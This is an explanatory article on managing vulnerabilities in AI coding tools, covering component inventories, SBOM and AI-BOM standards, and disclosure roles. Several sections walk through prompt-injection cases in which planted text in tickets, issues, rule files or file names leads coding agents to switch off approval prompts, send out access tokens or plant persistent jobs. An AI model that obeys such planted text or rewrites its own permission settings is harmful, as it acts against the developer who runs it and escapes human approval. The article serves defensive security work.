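# Vulnerability management for AI components in software supply chains

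## AI components in the software supply chain and the work of managing their flaws

Vulnerability management is the work of finding and fixing security weaknesses in software and getting the fixes onto the machines that need them. A *vulnerability* is a weakness that someone can exploit to compromise a product's confidentiality (by reading data without permission), integrity (by altering data) or availability (by stopping the product from working). Over the past few years, developers have built language models, programs that generate text by predicting what comes next, into the tools they use to write and ship software. These tools also have vulnerabilities, some of which fit poorly into the routines that makers and users developed for older software.

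In a typical case, a developer opens a project in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and asks it to fix a login page that rejects valid passwords. The assistant reads the source files, settings, README, bug report, and perhaps a web page about the library involved. It then edits files, installs packages and runs the tests, all with the developer's own permissions. Anthropic offers a manual mode that starts read-only and requires approval for edits and most commands, but it warns that an approved command can still write anywhere the user's account can. Terminal sessions now start in auto mode by default, in which a second model reviews actions and blocks the ones it judges unsafe, so the developer sees only some of the commands that run under their name.

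### The components along the path of one change

A *software supply chain* is all the code, tools, services and people that software passes through before it runs. An *AI component* is any part of a developer tool or platform that contains or serves a language model, including add-ons to an assistant. The login repair passes through most kinds of AI component before release.

The change may begin in an *editor assistant*, such as Cursor or GitHub Copilot, which works inside the developer's code editor, or in a *command-line agent*, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI, which works from the terminal. An assistant counts as an *agent* when it can act through tools without the user requesting each step. Each action starts as a *tool call*, a request from the model for the surrounding program to do something, such as write a file or run a command. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding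 Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) dates code completion to 2020, conversational assistants to 2022 and agents to 2024. The difference between editor and terminal matters less than it did, since both kinds of assistant now run commands on the developer's machine.

Agents also take add-ons called *skills*. A skill is a folder containing a file of instructions, SKILL.md, and sometimes scripts. Under the open Agent Skills format, an agent loads only each skill's name and description at startup. When a task matches, it reads the full instructions and follows them, running the bundled scripts where needed. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, counted 48,682 skills in ClawHub, the largest public registry, in March 2026. Of these, 44.3% contained executable code and the rest were plain language. Plain-language skills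 can also be unsafe. *SkillGate* (2026) points out that scanners that look for bad code pass over a Markdown file, although its text shapes what the agent does as soon as the agent reads it.

An *MCP server* is a program that offers tools or data to an assistant through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic launched in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. For the login repair, it might fetch the bug report from the team's ticket system. A *plugin* bundles such add-ons. Anthropic defines a Claude Code plugin as a directory of skills, agents, hooks (commands that run at fixed points in a session), MCP servers or other components that load as one unit. Other makers use the word differently. According to *@skills* (2026), Claude Code puts skills inside plugins, OpenAI's Codex application lists plugins and skills side by side, and Cursor has seven parallel categories.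 An organisation that asks its teams which plugins they have will therefore get answers that are not comparable.

Whenever the agent needs the model's next step, it sends text, including source code, to wherever the model runs. Some teams route this traffic through a *model gateway*, a service such as LiteLLM that gives many tools one way to reach models and helps limit cost. Others run a model themselves from a *model file*, which stores a trained model's weights. In some formats, loading the file can run code, so the file can affect the software wherever a test server or the product loads it.

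After the developer uploads the change, an assistant built into the code-hosting platform (a *platform feature*) may review it, comment on the bug report or propose a further change. On a public project, anyone who can open an issue can give that assistant text to read. Maloyan and Namiot rank this ability lowest on their scale of attackers.

Little of this tooling ends up in the shipped product. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, still counts it as part of the supply chain because a developer's workstation holds source code, logged-in sessions, cloud credentials and connections to build and deployment systems. The same argument applied to compilers and editors, and the 2020 SolarWinds breach had already shown how far an attacker could get through one trusted update. Unlike those earlier tools, agents read outside material and run commands in the same session. They can also invoke third-party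 tools, skills and MCP servers during execution, as *AgentFlow* (2026) describes, so the supply chain may grow while they work.

### The cycle and who does the work

Managing the flaws in these components is a cycle, and most of the difficulty lies in the handovers.

| Step | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| List | Record which AI components are in use and what each can reach | User organisation |
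| Find | Notice a weakness, by testing or by accident | Researcher, maker or user |
| Report | Tell the maker privately, with enough detail to act on | Reporter, sometimes through a coordinator |
| Classify | Decide whether it is a vulnerability; name it, record its cause, score it | Maker, or another body with authority to assign identifiers |
| Repair | Change the component and check that the change holds | Maker |
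| Roll out | Get the repaired version into use | User, or the maker for hosted parts |
| Respond | Contain the damage if someone has used the flaw, or if the component is malicious | User, with help from the maker |
| Limit | Cut back what the component can reach, so that the next flaw does less harm | User, and the maker through its defaults |

The roles in managing AI flaws come from ordinary software. CERT/CC, the coordination centre that has handled vulnerability disclosures since 1988, names five: finder, reporter, vendor (the maker), deployer (the user who has to install the repair) and coordinator (an outside party that helps the others cooperate). One organisation often holds several roles, and CERT/CC gives the example of a cloud provider that is both vendor and deployer. This overlap is common for AI components. Where the model and much of the logic run on the vendor's servers,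 the vendor both repairs the flaw and deploys the repair, and users may never learn that anything was wrong. A company that writes a skill for its own staff is also both vendor and deployer, and quite possibly has no address for outside reports.

Add-ons increase the number of makers a developer depends on. Anthropic reviews MCP connectors against its listing criteria before adding them to its directory, but it does not audit the security of any MCP server. A developer who connects Claude Code to four outside servers may therefore depend on five makers that respond to vulnerability reports at different speeds.

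On the user's side, WA SOC's *Baseline for Vulnerability Management*, a guide from the Western Australian government, adopts five principles from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The first two are to update by default and to know what systems the organisation has and who is responsible for them. Both are harder when a single developer can add a skill by copying a folder.

Everyone in the cycle also needs to know they are discussing the same flaw. A *CVE ID* (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the public identifier of one vulnerability, such as CVE-2025-53773. A *CNA* (CVE Numbering Authority) is an organisation that the CVE Program authorises to assign these identifiers and publish the matching records. Many CNAs are makers that assign identifiers to flaws in their own products. This gives them some say over what counts as a flaw, but the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering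 Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) let anyone who disagrees dispute the decision. The rules also forbid CNAs to assign or refuse an identifier solely because the product is AI.

*CWE*, the Common Weakness Enumeration, is a public catalogue of types of mistakes. A CVE ID identifies one flaw in one product, while a CWE entry describes the kind of mistake that causes such flaws, such as passing outside text to the operating system's command line without checking it. *CVSS*, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, is a formula that turns facts about a flaw, such as whether the attacker needs an account and how much damage an attack could do, into a severity score from 0 to 10.

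*Coordinated disclosure* means reporting a flaw privately and publishing it after the maker has had time to repair it. CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* explains that public knowledge of a vulnerability can help attackers if deployers have no remedy to apply. For Claude Code, Anthropic asks people who find a flaw to keep it out of public view, report it through HackerOne (a service that handles such reports for companies), include steps that reproduce it, and allow time for a repair.

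### Flaws, malicious components and insecure code

A flaw in a component, a malicious component, and insecure code written by an AI assistant each need different treatment, but discussions of AI tools and security often conflate them.

Li and colleagues separate flaws from malware by intent. A vulnerability is a weakness that the author introduced unintentionally. Finding one means tracing how data moves through legitimate code and checking its dependencies, whereas finding malware means looking for evidence of malicious behaviour. *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026) cites an MCP package of each kind. A flaw in mcp-remote let an untrusted MCP server run operating system commands on the machine of anyone who connected to it, while postmark-mcp deliberately harvested its users' emails. Users of mcp-remote needed a corrected version, but users of postmark-mcp had to remove the package and work out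 what it had taken.

The CVE Program makes a similar distinction. General-purpose code that is deliberately malicious must not count as a vulnerability, but a legitimate product that someone has modified to become malicious may count as one. The tampered copies of the Claude Code extension that circulated in October 2026 fall into the second category. A skill that was malicious from its first release most naturally falls into the first, so an organisation that watches only for new CVE IDs will probably not hear about it. Some malicious releases do appear in the databases, and Li and colleagues had to exclude three advisories describing them from their review of flawed dependencies.

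Insecure code that an AI assistant writes into a developer's own product is a flaw in that product, and ordinary code review and testing are the places to catch it. Likewise, insecure code that an assistant writes into a skill or an MCP server is a flaw in that component, and it makes no difference to the reporter or the user who wrote it. AI authorship matters here only when flaws are repaired, since agents now help write security fixes. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) searches the code changes behind GitHub's reviewed security advisories for traces of coding agents. It treats the matches only as candidate AI-associated repairs, because a trace of an agent in a change does not prove that the agent wrote it.

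### What differs from ordinary software

Much of an AI component is conventional code with conventional bugs. At a meeting of the CVE Board, which governs the CVE Program, participants stressed that most AI issues arise in the applications that use models rather than in the models themselves. But AI components still differ enough from conventional software to disrupt most steps of the vulnerability management cycle.

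*Prompt injection* means placing text where a language model will read it, worded so that the model treats it as an instruction. The attacker needs no access to the system. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (David C, NCSC, 2025) gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI tool to approve the application. In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers learned to stop that attack completely by sending the command and the user's input separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens, which are fragments of text, and predicts the next token. The paper concludes that prompt injection may never be completely fixed, and suggests treating the model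 as an "inherently confusable deputy", a helper with privileges whom someone with fewer privileges can persuade to misuse them.

Makers can repair much of the software around a model even when the model itself remains vulnerable. CVE-2025-53773, in GitHub Copilot, arose partly from the model's tendency to follow instructions in the text it reads and partly from Copilot's ability to write to its own settings file. One of those settings turned off the *approval prompt*, the dialog in which an assistant asks its user to allow an action. Text in a bug report or a code comment could therefore lead Copilot to turn off the prompt and then run commands. Maloyan and Namiot report that Microsoft patched the flaw in August 2025 by requiring explicit action from the user to enable automatic approval. Such text can still mislead a model after the patch, but it can no longer remove the approval prompt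 on its own.

Models also behave probabilistically, so an attack on a model has a success rate, whereas an attack on ordinary code more often either works or fails. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, planted hidden instructions in the rule files that developers import to guide Cursor and GitHub Copilot, gave the assistants normal coding tasks, and recorded which commands they ran. Across 314 test instructions, success rates ranged from 41% to 84%. The tool versions date from 2025 and the rates will have changed, but whether an attack succeeds on newer tools is still a matter of probability. A maker who tries a reported attack twice without success has therefore not refuted the report, and a fix may lower the success rate without bringing it to zero.

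Chance also makes it harder to tell whose flaw it is. Someone attacking a skill controls only some of the text that the agent reads; the agent composes the command from that text, the user's request and the skill's instructions. Li and colleagues ran 200 skills that their scanners had flagged, using a live agent and planted instructions. The planted command ran in 48.5% of them, but it reached a flaw in the skill in only 5.0%. In nearly all the other cases where it ran, the agent's own shell, the program that interprets commands, executed it before the skill had started. Repairing all of those skills would have left most of the attacks working, because the weakness was in the agent, which comes from a different maker.

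Finally, the component can change without the user changing anything. The maker of a hosted model can retrain or replace it on its own servers at any time. *Pinning*, or fixing a dependency to one exact, reviewed version, keeps the program on the laptop from changing but not the hosted model. Remote MCP servers can also change this way, and Maloyan and Namiot list an attack in which a server behaves well until the user has approved it and then changes. Defaults change too. In August 2026, a Claude Code session's starting mode depended on the user's plan, settings and where they launched it; by November, auto mode was the built-in default for terminal sessions. A security review from that summer may therefore describe a tool that asked the user before running a command, while the tool now in use has another model make that decision.

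## Listing the AI components in use and what each can reach

An organisation can repair, restrict or remove only the AI components it knows about, and many are added without a purchase or an installer. A useful list also shows which files and messages each component reads, which commands it can run, and which credentials it can access. The same extension poses a far greater risk on a laptop that holds keys to a production database than on one that holds a prototype. A useful entry therefore describes the component as a particular team runs it, with that team's settings.

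### Finding the components

Most of the AI components in use are on developers' machines. Software that manages company laptops will list the installed editors but may miss their extensions, which are usually in the user's own folder, so the search has to include each editor's own list of extensions. Command-line agents appear in the records of package managers such as npm, which installs JavaScript software, and in the settings folders they leave in the user's home directory. Network logs of traffic to model providers help find the rest, such as an agent that someone downloaded and ran once. These logs show that a machine connects to a model, but not what the tool on that machine is allowed to do.

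Other components don't run on laptops. An administrator can see in a code-hosting platform's settings which assistant features are on and which outside applications can write to repositories. Agents in automated build jobs, which test and package code after each change, are easier to overlook. To find them, someone has to search the job definition files for steps that start an agent, and the stored secrets for model providers' keys. MCP servers can be configured in more places, including project, user and editor settings, and some remote servers are tied to a user's online account.

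Repositories also hold files that steer agents. *Scanning the Harness*, a Red Hat study (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026), calls these files the agent's *harness*. They include standing instructions (in files such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md), skills, hooks, MCP declarations and definitions of subagents, the helpers to which an agent delegates work. The median harness in the study's main sample had six components, and the largest had 500, so an inventory entry that names only the agent, such as "Claude Code", is rarely complete.

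Some vendors sell tools that do much of this searching. Snyk, for example, advertises one that builds an inventory across machines, repositories, MCP servers and agents. Teams can also gather a good part of the inventory more cheaply when they adopt a tool, before anyone runs a scanner. Thoughtworks wants the team that builds the software to take first responsibility for its tools, and to ask why each one is needed, where it comes from, what access it requires and who will maintain it.

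### What a software bill of materials adds

An *SBOM* (software bill of materials) is a machine-readable list of the parts of a piece of software. It complements the organisation's own inventory, which records which products run where. The current baseline is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in July 2026 with partner agencies abroad. It lists eight facts to record about every component: its name, producer, version, identifiers, licence, dependencies, hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if the file does) and the method used to compute the hash. Nine more fields describe the SBOM itself, such as who wrote it and when.

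The list should include indirect dependencies, which are components that other components bring in. If the list is complete and a flawed library isn't on it, a customer can conclude that the flaw doesn't affect the product. If information is missing, the SBOM's author should state whether it is unknown or deliberately withheld.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of products with digital elements to keep an SBOM in their technical documentation. According to GitLab's buyer's guide *SBOM-Tools auswählen*, the SBOM must cover at least the direct dependencies, and the requirement applies from December 2027.

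The two dominant SBOM formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security non-profit OWASP. Both can now describe AI components. An SBOM that also covers models, data and prompts is called an *AI-BOM*. CycloneDX's version is the machine-learning bill of materials, which lists the model, its training datasets, the prompt templates that come with it and the software frameworks around it. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* explains how to fill one in. Publishers do not always give their models version numbers, so the guide's example identifies Qwen-7B by the commit hash of its Hugging Face repository. A team that runs its own model file can use that hash to tell whether two machines have the same model.

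SPDX added AI and dataset profiles in version 3.0, released in April 2024. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes these profiles as recording a model's origin, architecture, training and known risks. SPDX published the first release candidate of version 3.1 in January 2026, and Bennet's abstract for a talk on that version lists new entries for agents, prompts and retrieval (looking up documents for a model to read). SPDX's *News & Announcements* had not reported a final release by mid-October.

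Government guidance describes whole AI systems most fully. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, a voluntary list in seven clusters: the document itself, the system, its models, its datasets, its infrastructure, its security properties and its performance. For a developer tool, the most useful entries are probably the data flow, including the outside services the system calls, and a link to the system's known vulnerabilities. CISA's July document adds no AI fields of its own and refers readers to the G7 list.

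*AIBoMGen* (2026) finds, however, that few organisations use either kind of list, because awareness is low, mature tools are lacking and upkeep takes manual effort. A customer who asks the maker of an editor assistant for an AI-BOM may well not get one.

### What these lists still miss

Hosted models are the hardest components to list. The G7 list has fields for a model's version, last update date and hash, but only the maker has the file needed to compute the hash. Under the guidance, AI-BOM authors enter "unknown" when they cannot compute the hash or the producer gives no version. An AI-BOM can therefore be formally correct and still not change when the maker replaces the model.

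CISA wants a new SBOM for every release, but if a plugin updates itself, the SBOM for release 1.4 cannot show that the laptops moved to 1.5 overnight. CISA acknowledges that online services change so often that issuing a new SBOM each time might overwhelm suppliers and customers, and suggests that customers could fetch snapshots through an API instead.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) can miss the plain-text instructions that steer an AI agent. CISA lets SBOM authors leave out files that are not code, though they may include configuration files that matter for security. CycloneDX records prompt templates as part of a model, but an agent's instructions often belong to the customer and sit in a repository that the maker never sees. The customer can cover these instructions by listing each file with the commit hash of the version someone reviewed.

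Permissions are the largest omission. The G7 group considered a field for a system's autonomy and recognised that it would help in judging the damage from a compromise, but decided against a separate element. SPDX 3.0 does have an autonomy field, but ND-CRANE's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package* lists it as optional. The planned version 2.0 of CycloneDX would go much further. According to OWASP CycloneDX, it would record what an agent may do, which tools it may call, where a person must approve, and what the agent actually did. OWASP CycloneDX expected to release it this autumn, with approval by the standards body Ecma International in December. Even so, a maker can only declare what its product permits by default, because what the product may do on a customer's machines depends on the customer's settings.

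### What a scan of 3,171 repositories found

Many of those settings sit in repositories, where anyone with access can check them. Kapner and colleagues did this for public GitHub projects. They gathered 9,295 candidates from GitHub topics, mentions of configuration files in READMEs, thirty curated lists and plugin marketplaces. They then dropped projects with no agent components or only instruction files, as well as very sparse ones, copies and failed scans. This left 2,660 *setups*, which combine at least two types of component, and 511 *collections*, which offer five or more skills and little else. Their scanner looked for six things:

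| Finding | Why it matters | Setups | Collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP package with no fixed version | The same file can start different code tomorrow | 9.8% | 0% |
| Broad permission to run commands | The agent can run almost anything without asking | 2.5% | 0% |
| Skill that pre-approves broad tool use | The skill brings its own permissions | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| Subagent with no description | Claude Code skips the subagent | 0.8% | 0% |
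| Skill with no header block | Some assistants may not load it | 2.3% | 3.5% |
| Skill header with no description | As above | 0.2% | 0% |

At least one of the three security exposures listed first appeared in 409 setups (15.4%). Among setups that declared an MCP server, 24.5% left a package version unpinned, so checking for unpinned versions is the most likely to find a problem. Collections have zeros in the first two rows because by definition they contain no MCP declarations or settings files.

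To test these results, the team repeated the checks with a second program and had a language model judge the cases where the programs disagreed or the context mattered. One of the researchers then reviewed 743 repository-and-rule pairs by hand, including some from weaker categories excluded from the headline figures, and agreed with the earlier labels in 93.3% of them. In the 157 pairs that the model had decided, agreement fell to 70.7%, with a kappa of 0.23 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The model was therefore a weak guide in these cases, but its judgements barely affect the totals. The share of setups with any of the six findings is 17.9%, and it would be 17.8% if the team rejected every disputed pair and 18.3% if it accepted them all.

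Agreement between the two programs could not reveal mistakes they shared. Both treated blanket permission for `find`, a file-search command that can also start other programs, as permission to run anything. According to Claude Code's documentation, that permission does not cover the forms of `find` that run programs or delete files. Correcting the mistake removed 62 findings. A skill's `allowed-tools` field is also easy to misread. In Claude Code, it pre-approves the listed tools until the user's next message and leaves the others available, although it looks like a restriction. A project setting that bypassed approval stopped working in version 2.1.257, so anyone who records an assistant's settings also needs to record its version.

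The study is limited because its reviewer had helped build the method, nobody checked the files the scanner passed over, and the team did not run the agents to see what effect the settings had. The sample also favours projects that advertise their agent tooling, so private company repositories may be quite different. The 15.4% is best read as a reason to run the same checks on your own repositories, which takes little effort because each check needs only one file.

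### A worked record

Suppose a payments company has forty developers who use an editor assistant called Larkspur (an invented product). Its record on 2 November might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 4.2.1 on 37 laptops, 4.1.8 on three | Does a newly published flaw affect us, and on which machines? |
| Model | "Larkspur Large", hosted by the maker; exact version unknown | Do our earlier tests still describe this tool? |
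| Update channel | Editor marketplace, automatic | How soon will a repair arrive, and could a bad release arrive the same way? |
| Plugins | Ticket connector (MCP server, no fixed version); test-writing skill, reviewed copy at commit 9f2c41e | Which other makers do we depend on? |
| Data read | Open project; support tickets, which customers write; web pages | Who can put text in front of the model, and what could leak? |
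| Commands allowed | Test runner and any Python program without asking; others after an approval prompt | What can happen before a person sees it? |
| Credentials reachable | Developer's code-hosting token, which can push to 112 repositories; ticket-system key; no production access | Which keys do we revoke after a compromise? |
| Owner | Payments tools team; one named engineer and a deputy | Who decides, and who installs the repair? |
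| Advisory feed | Maker's security page and the connector's advisories; maker's reporting address | How will we hear of a flaw, and where do we report one? |

Together, the rows show a problem that no single row does. The assistant reads tickets written by customers and can run any Python program without asking, on a machine with a token that gives push access to 112 repositories. The Python permission was probably added so that the assistant could run one test script, so the obvious change is to narrow it to that script. A list of product names would not have shown the need for this change.

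The record starts to go out of date immediately. On 5 November the marketplace updates most laptops to version 4.3.0. On 9 November the maker replaces the hosted model without changing any file at the company. Three days later a developer, tired of an approval prompt, sets Larkspur to always allow a command, which changes the settings on that laptop only. The following week npm installs a newer ticket connector because the configuration didn't specify a version. At the end of the month the engineer named in the record changes teams, and advisories go to a mailbox that nobody reads.

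Scanners can catch the first, third and fourth of these changes if they run every day on the machines themselves. GitLab's guide warns that a handmade SBOM is out of date with the next commit, and a handwritten list of extensions will not stay accurate much longer. The company can detect the new model only through the maker's announcements or by repeating its own tests. Someone has to check the owner's name whenever staff move. A date and source beside each field let a reader see which entries to doubt.

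Old versions of the record are worth keeping too. According to Thoughtworks, the tampered Claude Code extension was available in Cursor's marketplace for about 11 hours on 29 October 2026. A company that scanned its laptops on the 28th and 30th could have missed it if the machines had updated again before the second scan. The company would then need to check the marketplace's or the editor's update logs to find out which laptops had installed it.

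## How flaws arise in assistants that read untrusted text and act on it

At the payments company in that record, anyone who can open a support ticket can give text to Larkspur, an assistant that acts on a developer's machine. Real flaws in AI coding tools usually start similarly, with text, files or a web page from a stranger. Some attacks work through the model, while others exploit a fault in the ordinary program around it without involving the model.

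### From a ticket to a command

Suppose a developer asks Larkspur to look into a complaint about a failed refund. The ticket connector fetches the complaint, and Larkspur adds it to the model's *context*, the text the model receives each time it chooses a next step. The context already contains the maker's standing instructions, the developer's request and parts of the project. If the customer included a sentence addressed to coding assistants in the ticket, the model receives that too. Liu and colleagues point out that even a neutrally worded sentence can work as an attack, because the model may mistake it for another project requirement.

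The model then has to work out what the developer wants, and it cannot reliably separate the request from the ticket, even though makers label the parts. The Stack, a technology news site, reported on tests by Michael Stepankin, a researcher at GitHub, who found that the VS Code editor properly separates user messages, system instructions and tool results when it sends them to the server. The server then merges them into a single text prompt. The labels become part of that text, so they influence the model but don't guarantee that it will follow them. Stepankin found Claude Sonnet 4 the most resistant to the test attacks but could still trick it reliably. That model dates from 2025, and newer ones may well be more resistant.

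If the model follows the planted sentence, it outputs a tool call. The program around the model can carry out the call, show an approval prompt or refuse. It can inspect what the call would do, but it can't determine whether the developer's text or the customer's prompted it, since the model's output looks the same either way. Makers therefore tend to decide by type of tool, and they sometimes misjudge a type. VS Code asked for confirmation before the assistant installed an extension, but not before it ran a tool for testing local websites. Stepankin showed that planted text could make the assistant use that tool to open an outside website and silently send a login credential in the address.

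Finally, the action takes effect with the user's permissions. The operating system lets the assistant do whatever the developer may do, because the developer started the program. A code-hosting platform that receives the developer's access token will probably log the change under the developer's name. A successful injection in a chatbot produces a bad answer that the user can ignore, but in Liu and colleagues' tests of coding assistants, planted instructions led to new user accounts, altered login settings and scheduled jobs that would keep running after the session ended.

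The result of each tool call goes back into the context, and the model uses it to choose its next action. This loop makes agents good at repairing software, but it also helps attackers. When planted text told an assistant to look for cloud credentials, the assistant first searched the entire disk, then narrowed the search to the home directory, which was faster. Conventional malware follows a script and may fail on a machine that its author didn't foresee, whereas an attacker who plants text only has to describe a goal, and the assistant works around the obstacles.

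### Why harm takes three things together

For such an attack to do damage, the assistant must read text that an outsider can write. It must also have tools it can use without a person approving each call, or credentials that give access to something valuable. Finally, it needs a way to change the system or send data out. Ari Marzouk, a security researcher, spent six months attacking AI code editors and found exploitable combinations of these conditions in every one tested. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover 30+ Flaws in AI Coding Tools Enabling Data Theft* (2025), the attacks combined injected text, tool calls that the assistant approved automatically, and a legitimate editor feature that leaked data or ran a command.

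Larkspur would be much safer without any one of the three. If it read only files that the payments team had written, the customer would have no way to reach the model. Few teams can arrange this, because outside text arrives by many routes. In Windsurf, another AI editor, a file name could carry an instruction into the prompt (CVE-2025-36730). Liu and colleagues also list a Cursor flaw that let an attacker take over the agent through one unread message in a public chat channel when the user asked for a summary (CVE-2025-54135).

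Requiring a person to approve every action removes most of the assistant's independent authority if the person reads each prompt and the prompt is accurate. But developers who see dozens of prompts a day stop reading them, and the prompts may also be inaccurate. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports that in six assistants, symbolic links could steer the agent's changes outside the project folder.

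The remaining option is to restrict the ways an assistant can send out data or run commands, which is difficult. A tool that fetches web pages can also send data out, because the address it requests can contain the data. Liu and colleagues found that switching off the assistant's direct access to the terminal did not fully solve the problem. Planted text could still lead the assistant to write harmful commands into the source code, and those commands would run with the developer's permissions the next time the developer ran the program, perhaps a day later.

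Weakening a condition is worthwhile even when developers can't remove it entirely. For example, a read-only assistant with web access can leak source code but cannot change it. For each new feature, developers can check whether it brings in outside text, gives the assistant more authority, or adds a way to send data out.

### Settings and prompts that gave the model too much reach

The GitHub Copilot flaw mentioned earlier, CVE-2025-53773, let planted text turn off the assistant's approval prompts. *GitHub Copilot*, a post on the security research blog Embrace The Red, explains how. In agent mode, Copilot could create and edit files in the open project without approval, and it saved its edits directly to disk instead of proposing them first. VS Code kept some of its settings in the same project folder, including an experimental one, present in ordinary installations, that approved all tool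 calls automatically. Changes to that setting took effect immediately.

So permission to edit the project included permission to rewrite the assistant's own rules, and an attacker did not need to find a bug in the code that displayed the approval prompt. The post also identifies other files with this problem, such as the editor's task definitions and the list of MCP servers. When a developer uses several assistants in one project, one may be able to loosen another's restrictions, because their configuration files are often stored side by side. Protecting a single setting therefore leaves most of the problem unsolved.

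The blogger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025, and Microsoft, which was already tracking it, released the August fix about six weeks later. The official CVE record, MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), gives the cause as command injection, in which outside input becomes part of a command. That label fits the last step of the attack, but a developer who looked for poorly sanitized input would miss the design decision behind the flaw. The record also lists only Visual Studio 2022 as affected, while the blog's demonstrations used VS Code, a different editor.

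The principle that a program should not be able to widen its own permissions long predates language models. The unusual part is that a text generator that strangers can influence can now edit the files that set those permissions. The remedy is mostly ordinary engineering, since the program around the model can refuse any edit to those files, whatever the reason.

RoguePilot, a flaw in GitHub Codespaces, had a less common cause. Codespaces gives developers a ready-made working environment in the cloud, with Copilot included. Orca Security, a cloud security company, found that when a developer opened an environment from an issue (a bug report or request on the project's page), the platform immediately sent the issue's description to Copilot as a prompt, even though the developer had not asked Copilot anything. Anyone can usually open an issue on a public project, and GitHub lets writers include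 comments that readers of the page do not see but that Copilot still received.

The environment held an access token, usually with read and write access to the repository. Copilot was supposed to stay inside the project folder, but its check did not follow *symbolic links*, which are files that point to another location. A link inside the folder could therefore lead it to a file of secrets outside. When a data file names a *schema*, a description of its format, the editor automatically downloads that schema from the web, and the address it requests can carry data. Orca combined these so that an outsider could obtain the token and take over the repository.

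This case met all three conditions. The issue text was the untrusted input, the token and the unprompted tool calls gave the assistant authority, and the schema download provided a way to send data out. To address all three, Orca advises makers to treat text from issues and proposed changes as untrusted, avoid prompting agents with it automatically, restrict schema downloads, refuse links that lead outside the project, and issue tokens with fewer permissions and shorter lifetimes. Cursor had already turned off automatic schema downloads by default after an earlier report, while Codespaces left them on. The Hacker News reported that Microsoft has since patched RoguePilot.

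The new error here is sending the issue text to the assistant automatically. Code-hosting platforms have always displayed what strangers write, which is safe enough if the page handles the text properly. Using the same text as a prompt makes it a request for action. A better model would follow such requests less often, but the platform can remove this opening altogether by waiting for the developer to ask before it sends the text.

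### Flaws that did not need the model

When a developer starts Claude Code in a new folder, a trust dialog asks whether to accept the risk of working there. In versions before 1.0.39, code in the folder could run before the developer answered. GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) explains that this happened because Claude Code asked Yarn, a JavaScript package manager, for its version number. A Yarn project can include its own plugins and even its own copy of Yarn, which the version check could run.

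A flaw in Claude Code let a program from a stranger's project run with the developer's permissions before the developer had agreed to trust the project. According to MITRE's *Claude Code vulnerable to command execution prior to startup trust dialog* (2025), the attack required Yarn 3.0 or later and a developer who started Claude Code in an untrusted folder. The developer did not have to type a request, and the attack did not depend on planted text persuading the model, so even complete resistance to prompt injection would not have prevented it.

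Mistakes in startup order recur. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59828* (2025), published two months earlier, describes the same Yarn behaviour in almost the same words. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), published between the two, covers a separate bug in the trust dialog that also let project code run early. OpenAI's Codex CLI had a related flaw, CVE-2025-61260. The Hacker News explains that Codex started the commands listed in a project's MCP configuration without first asking the user. Reports also call this command injection, but the commands were exactly where Codex expected them, and the flaw was the lack of user consent.

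Such flaws come from treating a project's configuration as passive data. Build tools have run code from project folders for decades, and developers who work with unfamiliar projects have long had to allow for it. Coding assistants expose more people to the problem, because people now commonly open an unfamiliar project in an assistant and ask what it does. The assistant's maker can fix the order of events by delaying every outside program, even one that only seems to report a number, until after the trust dialog.

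Claude Code's editor extensions had a different weakness, CVE-2025-52882. Each extension ran a small server on the developer's machine so that the editor and the command-line program could communicate. That server accepted connections without checking who was making them. It listened only on *localhost*, the address a computer uses for itself, but a web page open in the developer's browser can also try to connect to local services because the browser runs on the same machine.

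Datadog Security Labs' *CVE-2025-52882* (2025) explains why the browser's usual protection did not help. The server used WebSocket, a type of connection that browsers exempt from the *same-origin policy*, the rule that keeps one website from reading another's data. The server's port number varied but was not secret. A malicious site that a developer visited could therefore use the server's tools to read local files and run code in notebooks (documents that mix text with runnable code), again without involving the model.

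Anthropic fixed the extension in June 2025 by adding a secret token, which the extension stores in a local file and the command-line program presents when it connects. Version 1.0.24 installed automatically but took effect only after a restart, so a record of installed versions may not show whether the fix is active. A related flaw in MCP Inspector, an Anthropic tool for testing MCP servers, also let a website run code on the developer's machine through the browser (CVE-2025-49596).

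Extensions without AI have the same weakness. In February 2026, the security firm OX Security disclosed that a remote attacker could take files from a developer's machine through Live Server, a web preview extension with over 72 million downloads, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Flaws in Popular IDE Extensions Allow Data Exfiltration*. Microsoft's own Live Preview extension had a similar flaw. The error, then, is trusting anything that connects from the same machine. An assistant makes this error more dangerous because its local service is designed to provide file access and code execution, whereas a preview server is only meant to show web pages.

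### Outside input that reached a command shell

Programs often start other programs by building a line of text and passing it to the shell. If part of that line comes from outside, the shell may interpret some of the outside text as a further command. This is command injection in its usual sense, and programmers have long known that they can prevent it the same way they prevent SQL injection, by passing each value separately.

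The mistake also appears in the connections between assistants and tools, as in the mcp-remote flaw described earlier (CVE-2025-6514). Liu and colleagues report another case in Cursor (CVE-2025-61591). In version 1.7 and earlier, an attacker could impersonate an untrusted MCP server while the user logged in to it, and inject commands that ran with all the user's permissions. Users expect the tool to open pages and exchange data during login, so they have little reason to be suspicious.

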